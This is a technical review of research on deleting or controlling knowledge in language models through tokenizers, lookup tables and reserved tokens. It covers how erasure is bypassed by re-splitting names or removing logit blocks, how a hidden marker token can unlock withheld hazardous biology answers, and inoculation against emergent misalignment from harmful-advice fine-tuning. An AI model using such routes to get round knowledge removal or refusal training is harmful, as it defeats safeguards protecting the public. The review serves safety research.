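If a developer deletes the entry for a name from a trained model's tokenizer, the tokenizer splits the name into smaller pieces. The model no longer looks up the entry's embedding, but it can often still recognize the name from those pieces.

When Kaplan and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on capital cities, splitting the countries' names in two lowered its accuracy only from 95% to 88%. The model had seen those names as whole tokens throughout its training, as it would have seen any word whose vocabulary entry is deleted afterwards.

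The test by Zheng and colleagues is harsher because they re-split the whole prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of short factual questions.

| Model and questions | Standard segmentation | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, WikidataQA | 81.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 70.0 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WikidataQA | 78.6 | 66.2 | 60.6 |
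| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 76.6 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B, WikidataQA | 73.2 | 44.4 | 41.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B, TriviaQA | 70.0 | 47.8 | 35.2 |

Even the weakest of the three models kept at least half of its score when every word was split into single letters. Deleting one vocabulary entry would change how only one word is split, so the loss should usually be smaller.

All three are instruction-tuned models, meaning they were trained to answer requests. Models without this training did much worse when given a prompt split into characters. Their replies were misspelled and repetitive, although some still reflected an understanding of the question. Zheng and colleagues found that such models treat the odd split as spelling mistakes and continue in the same style. A tester who saw only the garbled output could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

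Unusual splits do more damage outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages. Compared with the standard segmentation, random splits lowered scores by an average of 23.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% in Qwen3-8B and 9.9% in Gemma-3-12B. Most of the gap remained when the unusual splits were nearly the same length as the standard one, so longer inputs are not the main cause. Scores fell more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

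These losses are also partly reversible. When Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,100 English questions, each split in 30 ways, its accuracy on randomly split questions, averaged across all the languages, rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. Much of that gain came from the extra training, since fine-tuning on 30 copies of each question with the standard segmentation raised accuracy to 73.7%. Larger models were also more robust, which suggests that deletion will become a weaker barrier as models improve.

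Developers already delete many entries to make models smaller. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) reports removing up to 80,000 of 128,000 entries from Llama 3 models without a noticeable loss of performance in Estonian or English. *Prune or Retrain* (2025) found that deleting entries did not harm a multilingual model's ability to recognise names in Estonian text. Both projects kept the entries that mattered for their target languages, so the results mainly show the effect of removing tokens that the tests rarely needed. *VocabTailor* (2025), however, argues that fixed pruning discards information too early and lowers performance.

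It matters which entries are deleted, because the tokenizer builds some entries from others. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) deleted the merges that produce tokens two models handled badly. One of these tokens in Qwen3.8-27B was *rastructure*. Without it, the tokenizer could no longer build *Infrastructure*, a token the model had handled well. Across the vocabulary, the deletions fixed 41% of the bad tokens but broke 6.5% of the good ones, and the total number of bad tokens rose.

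Their solution keeps the tokenizer unchanged and runs a separate program on its output, replacing each bad token with a chosen sequence of smaller tokens. In ten models, this broke none of the good tokens. A developer could use the same program to stop a single name's token from being used without affecting any other word, but the model could still process the name from the smaller tokens.

### Under-trained tokens as a natural experiment

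A vocabulary can also contain entries that appear too rarely, if at all, in the training text for the model to learn them well. Researchers can use these under-trained tokens to separate the effect of having an entry from the effect of training on it.

Land and Bartolo searched models' weights for under-trained tokens. In models with untied embeddings, a token that never appears in the training text tends to have an unusually short input embedding. In models with tied embeddings, its vector points in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused. Land and Bartolo took the 2% of each vocabulary that these measures ranked as most likely to be under-trained and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

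Several of the models share a tokenizer, which makes the cause easier to see. Each count below comes from about 1,000 candidates.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer and trained the model on the same text, and almost every token worked. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer with different training text, and many more tokens failed. A model learns nothing from a vocabulary entry alone, so a designer who adds names to a vocabulary has to make sure the training text contains them.

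The type of entry also affects how many tokens are under-trained. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers that shared 90% of their vocabulary. One filled the remaining 10% with multiword entries and the other with more word pieces. Models trained with the multiword entries had far fewer under-trained tokens, probably because the last pieces that byte-pair encoding adds are very rare.

However, a token can be under-trained even when its string appears in the training data. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username *TheNitromeFan* and its fragment *TheNitrome*. The tokenizer uses the longer entry whenever it can, so the fragment's embedding gets almost no training. A model may therefore fail on a token and still know the subject through other tokens.

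Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. They define a bad token much more broadly than Land and Bartolo do, as any token that a model cannot repeat, spell and count the characters of. By this definition, between 12% and 20% of the tokens in each vocabulary were bad. One example is *fortawesome*. When a model received it as a single token, it described a game about building forts. When the model received the same string as smaller tokens, it correctly described a library of icons.

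They then asked five models questions about things whose names contained bad tokens. Replacing the bad tokens with smaller ones raised accuracy from 43.7% to 69.3% without changing the models' weights, while repairing the bad tokens' embeddings raised it only to 51.4%. The replacement program was not tuned to these questions, since it chose its splits by testing repetition, spelling and character counts. In many cases, the model already contained the facts, but the dedicated token had blocked access to them.

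This supports re-splitting a name to check whether an embedding edit has removed the facts, but the choice of split matters. Breaking each bad token into the two pieces that originally formed it repaired only 38% to 44% of them in three models, while searching all possible splits repaired 85% to 89%. A wrong answer with one alternative split therefore does not show that the knowledge is gone.

The problem is not confined to old models. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

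### Blocking a token in the output

A developer can also keep a token in the vocabulary but stop the model from generating it. The program running the model sets the token's score to minus infinity before the softmax, so its probability becomes zero. This multiplies every other token's probability by 1/(1 − p), where p is the blocked token's original probability.

This blocks only one of the ways to write the name. As Lesci and colleagues set out, the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that decode to it:

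P(string) = Σ P(sequence)

For example, suppose a model is about to name Harry Potter's school. In this invented case, it gives the token *Hogwarts* a probability of 0.90 and the token *Hog* 0.02, and the probability of *warts* after *Hog* is 0.95. Blocking *Hogwarts* raises the probability of *Hog* to 0.02/0.10 = 0.20, so the model still writes the full name with a probability of 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19.

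The developer could block *Hog* as well, but then the model could not use that token in text about farming. The developer could be more precise by stopping the model only when it is about to complete the full string. Even so, the model could describe the school without naming it, write the name in another script, or answer a multiple-choice question with the letter B.

Blocking a token happens after the model has computed its final state, so nothing inside the model changes at that step. Anyone who runs the weights with different software can leave the block out. Deleting the token's column from the output matrix is more permanent but has the same effect on what the model writes, and the smaller tokens that can spell the same text remain available.

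### Models without a word vocabulary

Byte-level models read text as bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store it, so they have no list of words to design. One English letter takes one byte, which makes sequences several times longer than sequences of tokens. Recent designs therefore group the bytes into patches and run most of the computation on those.

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), from Meta, decides where patches begin by measuring how predictable the text is. *KazByte* (2026), which adapts a similar approach to Kazakh, gives the rule. A small model estimates the probability p(v) of each possible value v of the next byte and calculates the entropy

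H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

A new patch begins wherever H exceeds a fixed threshold. If 16 letters were equally likely at the start of a word, H would be log 16, or about 2.8. After *Hogwa*, the next letter is almost certain and H is close to zero, so the rest of the name would probably fall into one patch. The boundaries depend on context, so the same name may be grouped differently in two sentences.

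*Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a small encoder turns each patch of bytes into a vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. Patches average about four bytes. Another design, H-Net, learns where to place boundaries as part of its main training, according to *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), which builds on it. H-Net has no separate model for measuring entropy.

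In a byte-level model, a designer cannot add, omit or delete an entry for a name. The designer might be able to edit a concept in the patch vectors instead, but the edit would have to work wherever the patch boundaries fell. No known study has tested erasure in such a model.

Speed has been the main obstacle to using these models, because BLT writes one byte at a time. Kallini and colleagues trained versions with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters that write several bytes at once. They estimate that their fastest version needs less than half of BLT's memory traffic, and up to 92% less if users accept lower quality. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) pursues the same goal with a different design. But Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues reported in *Bolmo* (2025) that every leading language model still used subword tokens, and the ten models that Tang and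 colleagues tested in 2026 all use byte-pair encoding.

Bolmo also shows that much of a model can survive the loss of its word vocabulary. Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3 7B, an ordinary token-based model, into a byte-level one. They kept its main transformer, replaced its output matrix with one that predicts bytes, and trained the result on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount typically used to train a model. The converted model remained competitive with the original on standard benchmarks. The extra training may have retaught it some facts, but most of its knowledge presumably came from the layers it inherited.

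Bolmo still uses the old input embeddings, however. At each byte, it finds the longest entry in the old vocabulary that ends there and adds that entry's embedding to the byte's own. If the old vocabulary contained *Hogwarts*, the model would look up its embedding at the final *s*. If a developer deleted that entry, the model would use a shorter one, such as *warts*. Minixhofer and colleagues kept the old embeddings for efficiency, and report that Bolmo could generally perform as well without them if it had a larger encoder.

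## Storing knowledge in tables indexed by tokens

An ordinary model has a separate vector for each token only at the input and the output. The layers in between, where the model recalls most facts, use the same weights for every token. Some recent designs add tables to those layers, and the model looks up rows by token or by short sequence of tokens. If the facts about a name were stored in the rows for that name, a developer could work out from the text alone which rows to delete.

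### STEM: a row for every token

The MLP layers of many current models use three matrices. For an input vector x, the layer computes

y = W_d (SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses most negative values. If the layer is a memory, as in the account behind ROME, the up-projection W_u produces an address, the gate W_g adjusts that address to the context, and the down-projection W_d holds the content.

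Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced the up-projection with a table U, which has one row for each token t in the vocabulary:

y = W_d (SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ U[t])

Each layer that uses this design has its own table. Google's Gemma 3n models already had smaller tables of this kind, called per-layer embeddings, which supplement the MLP instead of replacing part of it. In one of these models, each row has 256 numbers, while the MLP has an inner width of 16,384.

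Sadhukhan and colleagues trained models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, usually replacing the up-projection in a third of the layers with tables indexed by tokens. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 49.7% to 50.9% in the smaller model and from 55.8% to 56.6% in the larger one. Using the tables in half of the layers raised the smaller model's average to 54.2%. The tables increased the larger model's total size from 1.5 to 6.75 billion parameters, but it used slightly fewer of them for each token than the ordinary model. After further training, the larger model with tables scored 32.4% on MMLU, compared with 29.9% for the ordinary model. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence of how much either model knows.

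### Swapping Spain for Germany

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested whether the rows control what a model recalls. They gave the model the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and replaced the row for *Spain* with the row for *Germany* in every STEM layer, leaving the prompt and all other weights unchanged. The most likely next word changed from "Madrid" to "Berlin", and the leading candidates closely matched those for a prompt about Germany. In a longer test, the model wrote a paragraph about Berlin.

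Suppose that in a question about capitals, the gate's output is (1, 1, 0.1), the row for *Spain* is (3, 0, 2), and the row for *Germany* is (0, 3, 2). Multiplying each row elementwise by the gate's output gives (3, 0, 0.2) for Spain and (0, 3, 0.2) for Germany. If the first column of W_d makes "Madrid" more likely and the second makes "Berlin" more likely, swapping the rows changes the answer. But the column for Madrid is still in W_d, and any other token with a large first entry in its row could activate it.

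Like ROCR's edits, the swap makes the model treat one name as another, so it doesn't show that the facts about Spain were in the row.

Swapping is simple when both names have the same number of tokens, because each row has an obvious replacement. Sadhukhan and colleagues tried four ways of handling names with different token counts.

| Method | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | The original name is longer | Fills the extra positions with the row for a padding token, preferably on the left |
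| Copying | The original name is longer | Repeats the new name's rows until they fill every position |
| Selection | The new name is longer | Uses only the rows of its most informative tokens |
| Averaging | Any lengths | Puts the average of the new name's rows at every position |

With padding or copying, substituting the Czech Republic made the model describe Prague in response to a prompt about the United States of America. With selection, substituting the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland made it describe London. The paper describes averaging as stable across many examples, but its main text only demonstrates the edits and gives no success rates.

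These demonstrations replace rows at particular positions in one prompt. A permanent edit would have to change the stored table, where other phrases also use the rows for *United*, *States*, *of* and *America*. Overwriting the row for *of* would affect nearly every English text. A dedicated token is an advantage for permanent edits in STEM because its rows belong to a single word, though the word's other written forms may still have separate rows.

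### Engram: a row for a phrase

A table can also have rows for sequences of tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a design, Engram, developed at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Engram works as follows at each position in the text.

1. It merges different written forms of a token, such as *Apple* with and without a leading space or a capital. This reduces a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries by 23%.
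2. It takes the last two tokens as one key and the last three as another.
3. For each key, eight hash functions each convert the token numbers into a row number in a separate table. The 16 selected rows, joined end to end, form a memory vector e.
4. A gate compares e with the model's internal state h and decides how much of the memory to use.

The gate is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

where d is the length of h and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The model adds αW_V e to its internal state, along with a small correction based on nearby positions. If the memory fits the context and the number inside σ is 3, α is 0.95 and the model uses almost all of the memory. If the number is −3, α is 0.05.

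Indexing a table by sequences of tokens gives *Harry Potter* an address in the table even though the vocabulary has no entry for the full name. Cheng and colleagues found that the gate opened strongly at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way".

The address depends only on a short window of tokens. If each word is one token, "United States of America" and "Confederate States of America" end in the same three tokens, so distinguishing them requires a window of at least four.

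Names with a dedicated token have a different problem. Engram has no row for a single token, so *Spain* selects one set of rows in "of Spain" and another in "visited Spain". A name split into two tokens has a more stable address, because it always selects the rows for that pair, whatever comes before it.

Deleting those rows would leave other rows for sequences that include the name. The three-token sequences "about Harry Potter", "wrote Harry Potter" and "Harry Potter was" each have their own rows. A developer would have to collect many contexts in which the name appears and decide which of their rows to remove.

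The addresses also depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. A name written in another script, or split in an unusual way, selects different rows. A tester who checked an erasure by spelling the name with smaller tokens would therefore bypass both the rows that stored the facts and the edit to those rows. If the model then failed to answer, the tester could not tell whether the facts were gone or the new spelling had failed to retrieve them.

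*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia et al., 2026) avoids this dependence by computing the keys from the model's internal states instead of from token numbers. In models with about 2 billion parameters, it scored an average of 0.6 points higher than Engram on five benchmarks. Several spellings of a name might then share the same address, but a developer would have to run the model to find it.

### Models that use these tables

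The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters in two Engram modules, which use sequences of two, three and four tokens. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tables take up 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the stored model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one module for sequences of two and three tokens, which makes up 28% of the stored model. Its developers call the module a per-layer embedding, but it uses hashed sequences, unlike Gemma's. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also lists LongCat-Flash-Lite among the models with learned lookup tables.

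### Hash collisions

Engram uses hashing because a table with a row for every possible sequence would be far too large. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs (Lin, 2026, *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*). Different sequences therefore have to share rows.

A toy example with two tables illustrates the effect on deletion. Suppose *Harry* is token 12 and *Potter* is token 40, and their key is the two numbers written side by side, 1240. The first table has 7 rows and the second has 11. In each table, the row number is the remainder when the key is divided by the number of rows.

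| Phrase | Token numbers | Key | Row in table 1 | Row in table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 12, 40 | 1240 | 1 | 8 |
| birthday party | 56, 78 | 5678 | 1 | 2 |
| green tea | 23, 51 | 2351 | 6 | 8 |

Deleting both rows for *Harry Potter* also deletes half of the memory for *birthday party* and half for *green tea*. Deleting only the row in table 1 spares *green tea* but leaves half of the memory for *Harry Potter*. With several tables, two phrases are unlikely to share all their rows, but each phrase has more rows that it might share.

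The damage would be milder at the scale of a released model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash merges its vocabulary into 99,092 distinct tokens, which allow about 9.8 billion pairs. Each hash function has a table of about 16 million rows, so each row serves roughly 600 possible pairs, most of which never occur in real text. Suppose that a billion different pairs do occur. Deleting one pair's eight rows in a module would then affect about

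8 × 1,000,000,000 / 16,000,000 = 500

other pairs. Almost all of them would lose only one of the 24 rows that the module reads at that position. Erasing a thousand pairs would affect about 500,000 others in the same way.

A designer could avoid collisions for selected phrases by giving each one its own row. Lin did this for the 100,000 most frequent two-token sequences and the 100,000 most frequent three-token sequences, and left the rest in shared tables. In a model with 314 million parameters, the validation loss was 4.480 with this design and 4.481 with ordinary hashing, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The model also processed text about 11% more slowly than with ordinary hashing.

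Lin studied how well the model learned and did not delete any rows. But the list of phrases is fixed before training, so a designer could fill it with sensitive names instead of frequent phrases. Deleting a name's private row would leave the memory for other phrases intact. As with a vocabulary entry, the name would also have to appear often enough in the training text.

### Changing facts through the table

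*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that phrase rows can control a model's answers. Its method changes facts by editing only those rows.

It first has the model write several versions of a question, with different words before the subject's name, because those words determine which rows the model reads. It then searches for one change to the memory at the name's last token that makes the model give the new answer to all of them. Finally, it works out how to divide that change among the rows involved. If A records which question uses which row and B contains the wanted changes to the memory, the updates U are

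U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

The matrix Λ sets a penalty for changing each row. The penalty is higher for short or frequent sequences, which appear more often in unrelated text.

Suppose a question about Alex's employer uses one row for "of Alex", with a penalty of 0.3, and another for "employer of Alex", with a penalty of 0.1. If the target change in the combined memory is 1, the formula changes the first row by 0.23 and the second by 0.70. Together they provide 93% of the target change, and most of it falls on the second row, which other questions are less likely to use.

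Cai and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, the set of false statements also used to test ROME. They compared it with methods including MoEEdit and memory fine-tuning, which directly retrains the memory at the subject's name.

| Method | Edited questions, % | Rephrased questions, % | Unrelated facts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Memory fine-tuning | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
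| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Both methods that edit the memory preserved unrelated facts well, but only EngramEdit handled new wording reliably. Covering several phrasings in advance appears to solve much of the problem of addresses changing with the wording.

This edits the fact rather than erasing it. As with ROME, the old fact may remain elsewhere in the model, so the old answer might return if a developer set the same rows to zero. No known study has deleted a single concept's rows from a pretrained table and then tried to make the model relearn the concept.

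### How much knowledge is in the tables

Several researchers have turned off whole tables to see which abilities a model loses. Cheng and colleagues did this with a model of 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in Engram. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the information.

The released models depend on their tables less evenly. Chen and colleagues set every row of the tables to zero and measured accuracy on three sets of factual questions, including PopQA, which focuses on little-known people, places and works.

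| Model and questions | Original, % | Tables set to zero, % | Share kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, NQ-open | 32.7 | 23.4 | 71 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, PopQA | 39.6 | 26.7 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, TriviaQA | 75.4 | 65.7 | 87 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, NQ-open | 32.9 | 27.8 | 84 |

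Without its tables, DeepSeek's model lost more than two thirds of its accuracy on PopQA but less than a fifth on TriviaQA. Its answers remained well formed, but many of the facts were wrong. A large model, at least, seems able to recall well-known facts without the tables. But in the smaller model Cheng and colleagues tested, TriviaQA accuracy fell to 29% of its original level.

The gates follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about who wrote the novel *The Pianoplayers*. The tokenizer splits *Pianoplayers* into Pian + opl + ayers, and the gate was between 0.20 and 0.26 at those three tokens but only 0.035 at *The*. Storing the tables at very low precision also damaged knowledge of obscure subjects the most, lowering accuracy by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of PopQA subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter.

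This matters for private individuals, whose names are usually rare. In a model with phrase tables, deleting rows may remove the most knowledge for these names. This is uncertain because PopQA's subjects all have Wikipedia pages and are much better known than most private people.

The drop in score when the tables are turned off probably overstates how many facts they contain. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model of the same total size on the same data without Engram. It scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 50.7% for the Engram model, a difference of about 2 points. With its tables off, the Engram model would have scored about 15%, a drop of about 36 points.

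One explanation is that the tables store facts that the MLP layers would otherwise have learned. Another is that the facts are still in those layers, but the model uses the tables to recognise names. Cheng and colleagues found some support for the second. The internal states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the other model, which suggests that the tables help join a name's pieces. Without them, the model might fail to identify a name whose facts it still stores. They also caution that the model always had the tables during training, so removing them could itself cause errors.

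Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, found a similar pattern in much smaller models. He trained them on Polish texts printed before 1918 and tested them on 688 scored quiz questions. Some used Chorus, a design with hashed tables for sequences of two and three tokens and a separate table for single tokens. In the Chorus models below, the tables have about as many parameters as the rest of the model. The last column estimates the score of a plain model that predicts text equally well.

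| Model size without tables | With tables, % | Sequence tables set to zero, % | Plain model of that size, % | Equally good plain model, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 million | 21.1 | 4.5 | 16.1 | 18.0 |
| 204 million | 21.8 | 5.4 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| 349 million | 24.0 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 24.5 |

In the two larger models, adding the tables changed the quiz score little, but setting them to zero removed most of the score. At all five sizes Kocur tested, the model without its sequence tables did worse than a plain model that never had any. The quiz is small, and scores varied by up to 3.3 percentage points between training runs, but the drop after zeroing is much larger. Kocur notes that zeroing the tables also changes the input to every layer, so this test cannot separate lost facts from disrupted processing either.

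A relearning test could help show whether the facts were stored in the tables or in the rest of the model. If brief training on unrelated text restored the answers while the tables were still off, the facts must have been in the rest of the model. If it did not, the tables more likely held them. A developer would need this result before concluding that deleting rows erases the facts.

A model can also learn to ignore its tables. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for two models called Metis-1.6, describes how both learned to keep the gates on their hashed tables nearly closed. It suggests two causes: earlier layers already combined neighbouring tokens, and tables of about 1.7 million rows produced too many collisions. A designer therefore cannot assume that a model will store knowledge in its tables, and deleting a name's rows from a model like these would probably have little effect.

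### Facts added in removable units

Deletion is much easier to verify when the facts were never in the rest of the model. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) added facts to a frozen Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Each fact sits in a separate set of added weights rather than in Engram's tables, despite the method's name. The system selects a set by comparing the meaning of the question with a stored key, so the tokens in a name do not determine which set it uses.

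They used the invented authors from TOFU and split the facts into a set to forget and a set to retain. The table shows the share of each set that the model could recall.

| Facts | Before adding them | After adding them | After deleting the units to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| To forget | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| To retain | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Deleting the units returned recall of the unwanted facts to its starting level and did not affect recall of the other facts. The frozen model had no other source for the unwanted facts, so nothing remained in its weights to relearn.

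The experiment did not test removing knowledge that a model acquired during pretraining. If Qwen had already learned about the authors, deleting the added units would have left that knowledge in place. To get the same result for dangerous or private information, a developer would have to keep it out of the main model's training text and store it only in removable units.

A separate database offers the same kind of deletion and may work better. In another test, Siavoshian and colleagues asked two questions about each of 62 facts that had changed, one about the time before the change and one about the time after. Models that stored the facts in a single set of added weights answered none of the 62 pairs correctly. The same base model answered all 62 pairs correctly when it could look up dated records.

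## Reserving a token for dangerous knowledge or unwanted behaviour

Keeping unwanted material out of a model's training text is often impractical, because the same text also teaches something useful. A paper on a virus may cover both its treatment and its genetic manipulation, and a code sample may be well documented but insecure. A developer can instead attach a reserved token to the unwanted part, train on all of the text so that the model associates the token with that part, and withhold the token after training.

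### From control codes to inoculation

Developers have labelled training text for years to control what a model writes. Africa and Holmes list two forerunners of the reserved token. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained a model with control codes, labels that a user could later put in a prompt to choose a kind of text. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tagged pretraining documents as good or bad. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) report in *Mark, Don't Erase* that these tags, based on scores from a reward model (a separate model that rates text), reduced undesirable output.

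With quality tags, the developer asks for the "good" kind of text after training, whereas inoculation labels the unwanted material during training and leaves the label out afterwards. In the original version, inoculation prompting, the developer puts an English instruction, such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice", before every training example that contains such advice. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training changes the model's default behaviour less. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used the technique in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

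However, any user can bring the behaviour back by typing an English label. A reserved token avoids this if the developer stops the tokenizer from producing it from typed text. But a new token initially means nothing to the model, and earlier studies found that meaningless labels inoculate poorly, so researchers have tried several ways of giving the token a meaning.

### Marking hazardous sentences

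Lee and colleagues put a marker token before individual sentences in a collection of biology papers. To choose the sentences, they used a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a sentence into a vector. They took 1,000 sentences with terms from laboratory manipulation and 1,000 with terms from clinical medicine, and averaged the vectors in each group to get μ_M and μ_C. The hazard axis is

a = (μ_M − μ_C) / ‖μ_M − μ_C‖

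and a sentence's hazard score is the cosine similarity between its vector and a. As an invented example in two dimensions, let a be (0.71, −0.71). A sentence at (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.48 and one at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.14. With a threshold of 0.15, only the first gets the marker.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model continues its pretraining on 5,000 of the biology documents, with markers, and 10,000 general ones. In the second, it learns to answer 2,000 hazardous questions correctly when the marker comes just before the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when the marker is absent. About 7,000 ordinary examples help it keep its other abilities. Neither stage trains the model to write the marker.

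Lee and colleagues measured the result with a score that combines safety and usefulness. Let W be the accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of hazardous biology questions, and V the accuracy on virology questions from MMLU, with W₀ and V₀ as the original model's values. Then

safety = 1 − W/W₀, utility = V/V₀, score = 2 × safety × utility / (safety + utility)

In Qwen2.5-14B, W fell from 79.2% to 17.9% and V from 53.6% to 48.2%, which gives a safety score of 0.77, a utility score of 0.90 and a combined score of 0.83. The table compares these results with those of two other methods. "Other subjects" covers biology, virology and non-scientific subjects in MMLU.

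| Method | Hazardous biology, % correct | Other subjects, % correct | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | – |
| Token inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 0.831 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 | 0.421 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.688 |

Token inoculation also had the highest combined score in the four other models tested, which had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

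Marking 40.5% of the sentences, at a threshold of 0.15, gave the best result. With no markers in the first stage, the score was 0.701, so the second stage provides much of the benefit by itself. When 25% of sentences were marked, the model answered more of the hazardous questions, and when 86% were marked, it became worse at virology. The threshold of 0.15 matched the minimum hazard score of the questions in the second stage, which suggests that the two stages should cover the same material. When the model had to write its own answers, the best share of sentences to mark rose to about 64.5%.

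### Answers with and without the marker

Lee and colleagues then tested what Qwen2.5-14B does when the marker is present, absent or typed by a user.

| Condition | Hazardous biology, % correct | Hazardous biology, % refused | Virology, % correct | Virology, % refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 0.0 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| Provider puts the marker before the answer | 80.4 | 0.0 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
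| No marker | 10.1 | 86.3 | 45.2 | 25.3 |
| User types the marker, read as one token | 8.2 | 88.8 | 37.3 | 38.0 |
| User types the marker, read as five tokens | 2.3 | 97.3 | 15.7 | 77.7 |

The model refused most of the hazardous questions when the marker was absent. When the marker was in its trained position, the model answered slightly more of them than before training, so it had lost none of the knowledge that the benchmark measures.

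In the last row, the provider's tokenizer has no entry for the marker, so the typed string splits into five ordinary tokens and the model refuses even more often, the opposite of the dedicated token's effect. That effect also depends on position, since the single token failed to unlock the answers when it appeared in the user's question. In Llama 3.1-8B, typing the marker as one token also made the model refuse 99.2% of general-knowledge questions, so a provider would have a second reason to keep it out of user input.

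According to Lee and colleagues, keeping the knowledge makes refusal more precise. In a multiple-choice test, a model trained only to refuse turned down 97 of 166 virology questions, while one that had also learned the hazardous answers turned down 33. To test this explanation, they varied the share of correct answers in the marked training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that could answer more hazardous questions when the marker was present were better at refusing only hazardous questions when it was absent, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation is moderate, but it comes from a randomised change in the training data.

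Erasure may also be less safe than its accuracy scores suggest. When the models wrote their own answers, the RMU model was wrong 91.2% of the time, but at least one of three judge models found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its responses. That share was 6.9% for token inoculation and 3.5% for refusal training alone.

The method assumes the provider keeps control of the weights and the tokenizer. Its hazard score is also crude, because it measures how closely a sentence's wording resembles two lists of keywords.

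### Teaching the model what the token means

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used descriptions to give a new token its meaning. They wrote synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, named by the token, and behave well everywhere else. They trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model on 300 million tokens each of these documents and ordinary pretraining text. After general conversational training, they fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt saying that it was in quarantine mode. They then tested the model without the token.

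Fine-tuning on harmful advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. The inoculated model gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions like those in the fine-tuning data and 17% of questions on other subjects, compared with 49% and 41% for a model that had the same prompts but none of the special documents. Some versions of the advice were in German, in capitals, in verse or in the style of Shakespeare, and the inoculated models still picked up these harmless styles to varying degrees.

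The comparison model had no new token, so its tokenizer split the label into several existing tokens. The two models also differed in whether they had been given the documents, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the dedicated token.

Ordinary inoculation prompting, which uses plain English instead of a reserved token, led to less misalignment than the token on questions similar to the training data and about as much on other subjects.

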